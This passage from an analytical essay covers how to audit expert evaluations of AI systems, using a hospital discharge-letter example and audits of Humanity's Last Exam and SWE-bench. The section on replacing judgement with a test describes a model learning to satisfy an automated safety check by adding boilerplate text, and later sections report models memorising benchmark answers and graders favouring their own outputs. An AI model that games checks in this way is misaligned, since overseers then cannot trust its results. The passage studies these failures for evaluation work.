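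A match shows that A believed in the rule before seeing letter 37, and so didn't invent it to make the AI system look bad. The rule may still be false, just as Physician B could have sealed the wrong claim about pharmacy deliveries in good faith.

A dishonest expert could seal several contradictory lists and later reveal the one that suits the result, so the organiser should accept one list per person and publish all the hashes together. If the sealed text is short, such as "pass" or "fail", an outsider can hash the possible answers and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this.

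*First Proof* used encryption for the same purpose. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had never posted the solution online or presented it in a talk. They put the encrypted answers on the project's website, invited everyone to try the questions on AI systems, and released the answers on 13 February. The encryption kept AI systems from looking up the answers online before then.

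Sealing the answers didn't rule out every leak. The mathematicians had tried the questions on commercial AI models while choosing them. They had turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. The sealed answers also weren't enough to judge whether an AI system's proof was right, because a correct proof may look nothing like the author's. According to an article from Harvard's mathematics department, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped the AI systems.

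For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud account, without human help. They brought in 30 expert referees, three for each of the ten problems. Two or three referees judged each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name instead of the system's name. Referees counted an error as minor if they thought another mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

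The people who wrote the problems had also registered a statement in advance about how new their argument was and how hard the problem had been. The difficulty estimate is contextual knowledge, since only they know how long they took. Two of them stated that they had needed several days, but not weeks, to find their example in computability theory. A referee later pointed out that an expert who knew certain other work well could solve the problem in a few hours. Registering the estimate in advance kept the writers from adjusting it after seeing how the AI systems did, but didn't make it a good measure of difficulty for everyone else. Abouzaid and colleagues publish the referee's remark alongside the writers' statement, which seems the right way to handle a disputed sealed claim.

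### Scoring predictions against outcomes

The hospital can't send letter 37 just to find out whether it is unsafe. But a physician who understands the district should be able to predict things that happen to other patients anyway, such as whether a nurse's first visit will take place on the planned day.

Goldman thinks such a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only someone with the right training can check it today, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. A layperson who sees someone repeatedly make correct predictions can infer that the person knows something, without learning the astronomy. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works from tens of thousands.

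The hospital asks the physician for a probability in each case and calculates the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat. If 95% of first visits take place on time, someone who knows only that figure can say 95% for every patient and score about 0.0475. The physician shows knowledge of the district only by scoring lower than that.

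Forty patients would be too few to test whether a physician can predict which visits will go wrong, because only about two would, and the result would depend on those two. The hospital would learn faster from predictions of events that happen about half the time, perhaps whether a patient phones the ward with a question after getting home. Good predictions are evidence only of the kind of knowledge the hospital tested, so a physician who can predict which patients will phone may still know nothing special about the nurses.

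A physician can manipulate predictions by choosing easy cases, wording a prediction so vaguely that almost anything fits, or influencing the result by not chasing a late referral. The hospital should choose the cases, write down in advance what will count as the event, and ask someone other than the physician to record what happened. The scores may not mean much for months, so this method is more useful for deciding whose judgement to trust in the next evaluation than for settling the 11 letters in this one.

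### Inspection under confidentiality

Some of the 11 facts may be in files that the hospital can't show to outsiders, such as a social worker's notes about the daughter's trip abroad. The hospital can ask a physician from elsewhere to read the files under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a count, such as "the files support five of the 11 facts". Outsiders then have to trust that physician, rather than the hospital, about these facts.

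The hospital could manipulate the result by choosing a friendly inspector, showing only selected files or withholding an unwelcome report. Several auditing requirements help prevent this. The FRC's standard requires the auditor and the expert to agree on the scope of the work, their responsibilities, the form of any report and the rules on confidentiality, in writing where appropriate. An agreement between the hospital and the inspector should also give the inspector access to all the files and commit the hospital to publishing the result, whatever it is.

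The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board recently made its auditing standards stricter. For audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, an auditor may not use an expert who lacks the necessary competence, or whose objectivity is under a threat that the auditor can't reduce to an acceptable level (IAASB 2026, new paragraph 9A). As an example, the board says the threat may be impossible to remove when the expert played a significant role in preparing the information under audit. In the hospital, such an expert would be a physician who helped write the instructions for the letter system.

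An auditor is also solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when an expert has helped. A clean audit report must not mention the expert unless the law requires it, so the auditor can't use the expert's name to share the blame. A developer that leads an announcement with the number of physicians on its panel does what this rule forbids auditors to do. Whoever publishes the hospital's failure rate should be willing to defend it without pointing to the inspector.

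Keeping material secret from the public doesn't always keep it from the company under test. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded, has several hundred problems, but only 12 are public. In early 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues noted that the research organisation Epoch AI had all the solutions and OpenAI had some of them. An outsider interpreting OpenAI's score needs to know whether it comes from the part of the benchmark that OpenAI could see.

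First Proof has also received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the four systems in the second batch. Abouzaid and colleagues disclose this, don't use the donations to pay the editorial board, and asked the problem authors not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. They also published the solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so a sceptical mathematician can check the grading without trusting the organisers. An inspection of confidential files doesn't allow this.

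### Replacing the judgement with a test or a proof

Once the hospital has confirmed the weekend rule, it can stop asking physicians about it. A program can search a letter for every treatment that requires a nurse, compare the treatment dates with the rota and flag any day without cover. Anyone can run the program and get the same answer. Physician A's knowledge is then recorded in the program, so the hospital keeps it if A leaves.

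The program would catch the fault in letter 37, but it would pass a letter that relies on a daughter who is abroad. Once the developer knows the rule, its model may also learn to satisfy the program by adding "for weekend doses, contact the ward" to every letter, even if nobody on the ward can give the drug. Automated tests likewise passed patches that maintainers refused to merge. Physicians should therefore keep reading a sample of the letters that the program passes.

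Mathematics goes furthest in replacing trust in an expert with a check that outsiders can run. A program can grade answers to FrontierMath's problems because each answer is an integer or a symbolic expression, but it can't tell whether the reasoning was sound. For proofs, a mathematician can use a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Readers then don't have to rely on the author's or a referee's judgement that the proof is correct.

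The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author says. An author who defines one term slightly wrongly may correctly prove something trivial that looks like a famous conjecture. Checking the definitions takes an expert, but usually much less time than checking the whole proof. A proof assistant also doesn't assess whether an argument is new, readable or honest about its sources. The First Proof referees had to comment on those matters too, and were impressed, for example, by an AI system's novel approach to a problem about random processes.

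No one can write a formal statement of "this letter is safe for this patient", so for most professional work the choice is between a narrow test and an expert's opinion. A test is worth developing when the same fact will matter in hundreds of letters, as the rota does, but not when it matters in only one, as the daughter's trip abroad does.

### What is left when the context stays secret

If the hospital can do none of this for some of the 11 letters, because the facts are in a file that nobody outside the ward may open, an outsider has to decide how far to trust the physician. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts, and secrecy affects them very differently.

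| Evidence | Is it still available when the context is secret? |
|---|---|
| The arguments that the experts give | Mostly not, because nobody can rebut a fact they aren't allowed to see |
| Agreement by other experts | Only from people who know the secret and didn't all learn it from the same source |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Yes |
| Interests and biases | Yes |
| Track record | Yes, if the outcomes of earlier judgements are public or an inspector can count them |

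Secrecy weakens arguments the most, because the physician can answer any question by saying the information is confidential. Less obviously, it also makes agreement weaker evidence, because the few people with access to a secret file may all have read the same wrong entry.

Outsiders can still check a physician's credentials, because other people can vouch for the physician's training without revealing anything about a patient. They can also check for conflicts of interest, which Goldman considers one of the easier things for a layperson to find out. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with funding from drug companies. Knowing who paid for a report therefore helps a reader judge it, although a physician with no known conflict of interest can still be wrong.

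A track record is probably the most valuable evidence of the three, since it bears directly on how often the physician is right, but it is also the hardest to get. Goldman points out that jurors can't collect the past results of witnesses themselves, and most readers of an AI evaluation are in the same position. The hospital could publish such figures, for example that the clerk confirmed seven of the nine local facts that documents could settle. But that figure combines two physicians, and both errors came from the one who was new to the district, so the hospital should publish separate counts if that doesn't reveal who they are.

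*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is sceptical that laypeople can reliably choose between experts in this way, and proposes that philosophers give up the problem. The objection has some force for the 11 letters. Credentials, interests and track records are evidence about the physician, and they are the same for every entry the physician makes. They can justify giving all of Physician A's unverified objections more weight than B's, but they can't show which of A's objections are wrong.

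## Auditing a finished expert evaluation

Suppose the company behind the discharge-letter system offers it to a second hospital. Its brochure says that 20 practising physicians approved 94% of 1,000 letters. Two physicians judged each letter, so the record contains 2,000 judgements. The second hospital had no part in the evaluation and asks an auditor whether it can believe the 94% figure.

### Listing the claims and collecting the record

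The brochure's sentence makes several claims, and any one of them could be false. All 20 people have to be practising physicians, the letters have to come from the version on sale, and "approved" has to mean something the hospital cares about. If the instructions asked only whether a letter was medically accurate, a physician could approve one that leaves a patient without a nurse all weekend. The auditor writes out each claim and notes which part of the record could support it.

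The auditor then asks for the whole record, including the instructions and any judgements the company left out. Before choosing what to inspect, the auditor should get a hash of the file, as with the sealed lists described earlier, so that nobody can change the entries afterwards without the auditor noticing.

Missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. A company can raise its pass rate without changing any judgements by dropping a batch of letters after seeing the verdicts. Payment records can help reveal such gaps. If the company paid for 2,300 judgements and the record holds 2,000, there may be a good reason, such as a practice round, but the auditor should see the other 300.

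### Confirming who the experts were

The auditor repeats the identity checks used at recruitment. With a small panel, it makes sense to check everyone. If two of the 20 physicians were impostors, checking ten at random would miss both about 24% of the time. Checking all 20 takes ten hours, at half an hour each.

The auditor should also contact the physicians without the company present and ask roughly how many letters they judged and whether anybody asked them to change a verdict. If an impostor used a physician's name, the real physician will be surprised by the call. If the company won't release the names, an inspector can make these calls under a confidentiality agreement.

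### Recomputing the scores

The record contains 1,880 passes in 2,000 judgements, which matches the company's 94%, but the brochure presents that figure as a share of letters. Both physicians passed 910 letters, both failed 30, and they split on 60, so 91% of the letters had two approvals and 97% had at least one. A buyer who wants both physicians to be satisfied should use 91%.

Careful researchers also make slips that a recount can catch. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit discussed below, reports results for eight AI models, but its main table has seven. The text gives one model's gain as 10.79 percentage points, but the scores in the table differ by 11.5. Mei and colleagues, who studied how researchers report human evaluations, put their own agreement on yes-or-no questions at 81% with a kappa of 0.51, but the sample passage they offer other researchers as a template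 gives 73% and 0.54. These slips don't change the papers' conclusions, but an auditor can't assume that slips in the evaluation of a commercial product are equally harmless.

### Looking for irregular patterns

The auditor next recomputes the pass rate, leaving out one physician at a time. Suppose Physician 12 made 600 of the 2,000 judgements and passed every letter, while the other 19 physicians passed 1,280 of 1,400, or 91.4%. Physician 12 has then raised the overall pass rate by more than two points, to 94%, and "20 physicians" is a misleading description of how the company divided the work.

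Physician 12's median time was 35 seconds per letter. At about 240 words a minute, a 400-word letter takes 100 seconds to read, not counting the patient's notes. A fast pass is more suspicious than a fast fail, because a physician can stop reading at the first dangerous dose but has to read the whole letter to approve it.

The auditor should search the rationales for repeated wording. Honest evaluators will repeat short phrases such as "dose correct", but a long sentence that appears under two names is more worrying, since one person may be using both accounts or both people may have pasted the letter into the same chatbot. The auditor should also count changed verdicts. If physicians changed 40 verdicts, and 38 of them went from fail to pass, the auditor should ask who requested the changes.

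An auditor who finds an odd pattern should ask the expert about it before making any accusation. The psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 AI replies the same score for "boundaries" seemed to be clicking through the form, but in an interview could explain the standard behind the scores. Physician 12 may also have an innocent explanation, such as having read the letters on paper and entered the verdicts later.

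### How many judgements to re-grade

The auditor can't pay for physicians to repeat all 2,000 judgements, so experts who took no part in the original evaluation re-grade a random sample. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a company could pick its best work.

If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen judgements and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the record is wrong. If 5% were wrong, each judgement drawn would have a 95% chance of being right, so the chance of drawing 59 right ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. A higher error rate would make that chance smaller. The same calculation gives the sample size for other limits.

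| Error rate to rule out | Sample size needed, if it contains no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the record hardly matters unless the sample is a sizeable fraction of it. A clean sample of 59 supports nearly the same conclusion about a record of 2,000 judgements as about one of 200,000. For the last row of the table, however, a record of 2,000 needs a sample of only about 280.

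Most samples won't be clean. Suppose the fresh physicians re-grade 60 judgements and disagree with six. The observed rate is 10%, but another sample of 60 would probably give a different number. Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so fresh physicians would dispute between about 100 and 400 judgements in the whole record. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many re-gradings.

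A simple random sample can miss an expert who made few judgements. If one physician invented 20 judgements, a sample of 59 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. To avoid this, the auditor can take a few judgements from every physician and weight the results by how many each one made. The right sample also depends on which errors worry the buyer most. This hospital is mainly worried about unsafe letters that a physician passed, so it should spend most of its money on re-grading passes.

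### Why a disagreement is not yet an error

The six disputed verdicts show only that two physicians disagreed. The second physician may have overlooked something, or may not know a local fact that the original physician knew. An auditor who counts all six as errors assumes that the second physician was right every time.

The original panel's physicians split on 60 of the 1,000 letters, or 6%, so some disagreement with a newcomer is normal. The audit's interval of 5% to 20% includes 6%, so the sample doesn't show more disagreement than we would expect between honest physicians. If the fresh physicians had disagreed with the record on 20 of the 60 sampled letters, the auditor would have to look for another explanation, such as different instructions or physicians who hadn't read the letters.

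The auditor identifies the real errors through the exchange of rationales and, if necessary, the adjudication described earlier. Suppose this reveals two mistakes by the original physicians, one by a fresh physician, and two differences of opinion. The sixth case depends on a pharmacy's delivery times two years ago, which nobody can now confirm. Two confirmed errors in 60 letters give an interval of about 1% to 11% for the original physicians' error rate. The true rate may be higher, because the auditor doesn't examine letters on which both physicians made the same mistake.

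### Reporting what nobody could check

The audit report should state how much each gap could change the headline figure. Suppose the auditor couldn't reach two physicians who had made 90 judgements between them, all passes. If all of those letters deserved to fail, the pass rate would drop from 94% to 89.5%. This worst case is unlikely, but it lets the buyer see whether the gap could change the decision.

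Some gaps can't be quantified. The auditor may be unable to find out whether the company tried three panels and published the most favourable one, or whether the 1,000 letters resemble those of the second hospital's patients. These open questions belong in the report next to the figures, because listing only the successful checks would give the hospital the same false reassurance as the brochure.

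### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known audits so far are of tests that experts wrote. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to classics, each with a reference answer that a program can compare with a model's. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers.

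In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published a check of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, along with independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

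The errors were mostly wrong or misleading reference answers, which the original review had not been set up to catch. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the instructions did not require them to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. That is enough time to see that a question is clear and looks difficult, but rarely enough to solve a graduate-level chemistry problem.

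The selection procedure made the problem worse, because a question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a model's correct answer is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got through. Suppose that 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and that the models' answers never matched it. All 2,100 of those attempts would get through, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000. The prizes, $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, rewarded authors for submitting questions but did not reward reviewers for finding mistakes.

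The organisers dispute how much of this is error. They audited the test in two main rounds of 200 sampled questions each, and estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues report 18% after several reviewers had checked each question and its author could reply. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, which is closer to FutureHouse's. Fuller review therefore cleared more than a quarter of the questions that a single reviewer would have flagged. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the answer.

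Some answers also rest on contextual knowledge. The organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research, so a literature search may wrongly count against an author whose own experiment contradicts an older paper. Outsiders can't tell such an author from one who is mistaken. But authors who defend their own questions have a prize or a co-authorship to protect, so the estimate that 18% of answers are in doubt may be somewhat low.

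Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and internal adjudicators. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the author's explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these numbers don't show that three-quarters of the test was wrong. Among the repaired questions, incorrect answers made up 69% to 97% of the defects in answers, depending on the subject.

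Model scores rose by about seven to ten percentage points on the repaired test. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Part of the rise may be circular, because the team used answers from leading AI models to help decide which questions to examine and how to repair them. Human experts made the final decisions, but they could have accepted a model's convincing mistake as the new official answer.

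The organisers have made corrections. Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, announced in April 2025 that it had removed all the errors correctly flagged in a public bug bounty. FutureHouse's findings came three months later, so the bounty had not been enough. The Center for AI Safety has since maintained a separate version, HLE-Rolling, which it corrects using internal checks and comments from outside experts. The version of 17 September 2026 also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

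Researchers were still finding errors that month. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how AI models reason about physics, closely examined 99 questions from the exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers chose problems that need several steps of reasoning rather than a random sample, but the 16% error rate is close to the organisers' own figure of 15.4%.

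### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that METR's maintainers helped to test, had a much more thorough expert review. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three judging each one independently, and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this review was still not enough.

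OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asks for a change to how a program draws diagrams, but its tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

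The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers checked, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, since the other 362 may have faults too. Checking only failed problems is especially likely to miss tests that accept bad solutions, because a model passes them. METR's maintainers found this kind of fault when they rejected patches that had passed.

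OpenAI doesn't explain in detail why the first review missed so much. A likely reason is that the faults are hard to see until somebody submits a correct solution that fails. The engineers in 2024 judged whether tests looked fair at a time when AI models solved far fewer of the problems, while the later team could study a strong model's failures. Having six reviewers instead of three would also have helped the later team find more faults.

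Models had also seen some of the answers in training, which reviewers couldn't discover by reading the problems. OpenAI had one AI model question others about the test, and all the leading models it tried could reproduce the original fix or parts of the problem description word for word for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. An auditor can use such tasks to check for leaked answers, because a model that solves them has probably seen the solutions. Similarly, a model that gives the wrong answer listed in a faulty Humanity's Last Exam key has probably seen the key.

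OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the old test, then later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the set, while a review led by AI agents found 200, or 27%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The engineers formed their own opinions before they saw the automated analysis, which is good practice, but they didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Reviewing a random 59 of those would have shown how much the filter missed.

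OpenAI benefits when people attribute its models' failures to the test, and both of its audits began with tasks that seemed likely to be faulty. It also published evidence against itself, including evidence that its own model remembered the answers. Still, an outsider should give more weight to an audit that also checks a model's successes.

### What published evaluations leave out

An outsider often can't carry out the steps above because the published account omits too much. Mei and colleagues checked the 284 computational linguistics papers mentioned earlier for 20 details needed to repeat a human evaluation. Only 46% reported agreement between raters. Some of the rest had a single rater, so there was no agreement to measure, but even among papers with several raters only 51% reported it. About 30% said how the researchers resolved disagreements. Of those, 38% took a majority vote, 24%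 averaged the scores and 17% had the raters reach a consensus.

Nearly a quarter of the papers (23%) don't even give the number of raters, and 15% don't give the number of texts judged. Only 9% report any statistical measure such as a margin of error, and no research team calculated in advance how large a sample it needed. The typical paper reports seven of the 20 items, and none reports all 20. These counts are generous because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on an item, however thin.

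Papers probably report agreement between evaluators more often than they used to. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier review in which 18% of 135 papers reported it. In *LongEval* (2023), a survey of papers on summarising long texts, 12 of 44 (27%) did. These reviews cover different kinds of paper, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Only two of the 44 papers had released the raw ratings. An auditor needs those even more than an agreement figure, because anyone with the ratings can calculate the agreement.

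These are peer-reviewed academic papers. Companies' announcements get no such review, and many are a few paragraphs long, so they probably leave out more.

### What official rules ask for

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers who sign it agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in the risk in question. The Code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant PhD, experience designing a widely used evaluation method, and three years of work in a directly relevant field.

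Signatories also agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluations under the Code should be valid and reproducible, but the Code sets no minimum number of experts or level of agreement. It wouldn't cover the discharge letters, because it concerns large-scale risks from the underlying model.

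The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, and that organisations consult domain experts "as necessary". It also recommends documenting test sets and measures, and evaluating whether the measures work. An organisation could fairly easily follow this wording while doing very little, because it decides for itself what is necessary. The auditing standards described earlier are stricter about an expert's competence and objectivity.

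A buyer can ask for more than either text calls for. The second hospital could contractually require the company to hand over the full record, allow contact with the physicians and pay for a re-grading of 60 letters.

### Publishing the experts' names

Humanity's Last Exam required every contributor to give a name and an institution "to maintain accountability and accuracy". With names, anyone can check credentials, look for ties to the developer and notice if the same few people keep appearing on panels. Naming contributors didn't prevent the wrong answers, however, and the reviewers and organisers knew about the five-minute rule, but the question writers didn't.

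Experts have good reasons to want privacy. A physician who fails a product that the hospital's management has already bought may suffer for it at work, and one who passes a product that later harms a patient may face angry relatives or a lawsuit. A contractor who depends on a developer for income may hesitate to publish a harsh verdict under their own name. Experts who expect such pressure may give less honest verdicts if they know their names will be published.

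Publishing the experts' names without saying who gave which verdict only partly protects them. If 20 named physicians all passed a letter, readers know how each one voted. A contextual detail can also identify an expert if it fits only one person on the list, such as having worked in the district for 11 years.

For most evaluations, the best compromise is probably to publish each judgement under a fixed code, such as "Physician 12", and let an independent auditor hold the list that links codes to names. The auditor can then check licences and ask the experts privately whether anyone pressured them. HealthBench's published data identify physicians by anonymous numbers, so outside researchers could measure how strict individual physicians were. When a company uses particular experts' reputations to promote its result, as OpenAI did with the former medallists who marked its olympiad proofs,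 the case for publishing their names is much stronger, and the company should get their consent before they start judging.

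## Replacing some expert judgements with automated graders

Suppose the hospital starts using the letter system on every ward, and it drafts 1,000 letters a month. A physician who spends six minutes on each letter needs 100 hours to read them all. Whenever the developer updates the model, the old verdicts apply to a version that is no longer used. An automated grader could score 1,000 letters in an afternoon, and do so again after each update.

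Recruiting experts also takes effort. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) wanted physicians to compare AI answers to questions doctors had asked at work. OpenEvidence, whose clinical AI tool was one of the four systems under test, emailed 12,000 physicians. Only 149 completed the evaluation, and the study collected 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used the same 620 questions with eight AI models as graders and collected 4,960 rankings of eight answers each in their main test alone.

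### Building a grader from expert judgements

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes the process, using AI answers about news and politics as the example. Interviewers show senior experts real AI answers and ask what they noticed and what would have changed their verdict. A small team turns the interviews into written standards, each with a rating scale and room for a rationale, and revises them until outside experts apply them consistently. Other experts then label a set of answers. If two of them keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites it.

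Engineers build the grader only after that. They adjust it until its verdicts stop getting closer to the experts' labels, or match them about as well as experts match each other. At this stage they may change the grader but not the standards, since otherwise they could raise agreement by changing what counts as right. The last step is to test the grader on cases that nobody used to adjust it.

| Standard | Held-back cases | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Grader against the experts' settled labels (F1) |
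|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 146 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 147 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 159 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way the answer leans politically | 99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The team had set targets of 0.67 for alpha and 0.70 for F1, and only the experts' agreement on political lean fell short. The two columns can't be compared directly, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't. The grader did much worse on whole answers than on single sources. When the team averaged the source scores within each answer, the grader's averages correlated only 0.37 with the experts'.

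Some disagreements come from deep differences of opinion, which the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", rather than from unclear wording. In these cases a larger group of experts decides, by majority vote if necessary, so the grader learns the final verdict but not the minority's view. If the three psychiatrists who disagreed about "boundaries" had labelled its training cases, the grader would apply the majority's outlook to every reply. The paper acknowledges this problem and describes a plan to mark contested cases in future.

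The team also asked two AI coding agents to write source-quality graders without any expert labels. The expert-based grader identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' graders. The comparison was uneven because the experts' own categories defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents had never seen them. The result shows that a grader needs the experts' definitions, but not that the expert-based grader reproduces their deeper reasoning.

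All five authors list an affiliation with Forum AI, the company that offers this method. The company keeps its test sets secret so that developers can't train for them, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

### How well graders match experts

The result of such a test can depend heavily on which cases the experts check. *NPCBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on the care of patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer behind the nose. In one part of the benchmark, a grader decides whether a model's advice meets each of a list of criteria, some of which describe errors. Physicians checked four possible graders, first on 548 of these decisions and then on 1,013.

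Of the four graders, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the benchmark's main grader, agreed with the physicians most often on the first set (81.4%) and least often on the second (70.5%). Its kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.39. An evaluator who chose the best grader from the first audit would have chosen the one that did worst in the second. The second set came from only six patient cases, so its figure may not be accurate either.

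The grader's mistakes in the second audit were also lopsided. It recognised only 51.8% of the criteria that physicians considered met but correctly rejected 85.8% of the others. As a result, it withheld points for good advice and failed to deduct points for errors, and these mistakes need not cancel out. Overall agreement does not show this imbalance, so an evaluator should always ask for both rates.

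In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. When told to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Without that instruction, agreement fell to 64% and 60%, a difference of about one question in each field. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

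Lay people agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of the questions. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often wanted less detail. It also failed to flag answers that the experts considered harmful, such as one that gave a person a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

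Newer graders generally do better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which graders agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But one grader in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree, so this grader's 83% isn't very impressive. The 66% agreement reached by GDPval's grader looks respectable by comparison, since the human experts agreed with each other only slightly more often.

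A grader's overall agreement with experts can also hide poor agreement on some criteria. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked a grader of AI-written appeal judgments on 50 cases. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but 0.45 for consistency of the facts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a grader separately on every criterion, and cites a study in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. The hospital should do the same, since a grader that is reliable on doses may be poor at judging whether a patient will understand the letter.

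An automated grader has to match the experts only about as well as another expert would. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a panel of AI graders came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, although the second human panel scored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the AI panel.

### Graders that favour their own family

A grader may favour answers written by the same AI model or by its close relatives. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari and colleagues solve the problem by comparing different graders' verdicts on the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family each answered the 620 questions and then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. The measure of bias is:

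bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other models place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is 2. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, from 0.32 places higher for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The places in a ranking of eight average 4.5, so the biases would have averaged zero if every model had placed its own answer correctly.

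Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias, which appeared when the names were already hidden. It fell by 0.09 places when the researchers revealed them for 200 questions. The graders probably respond to a familiar style. They also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher when it was twice as long. The physicians' review of these answers is unfinished, so the study doesn't show which graders come closest to physicians.

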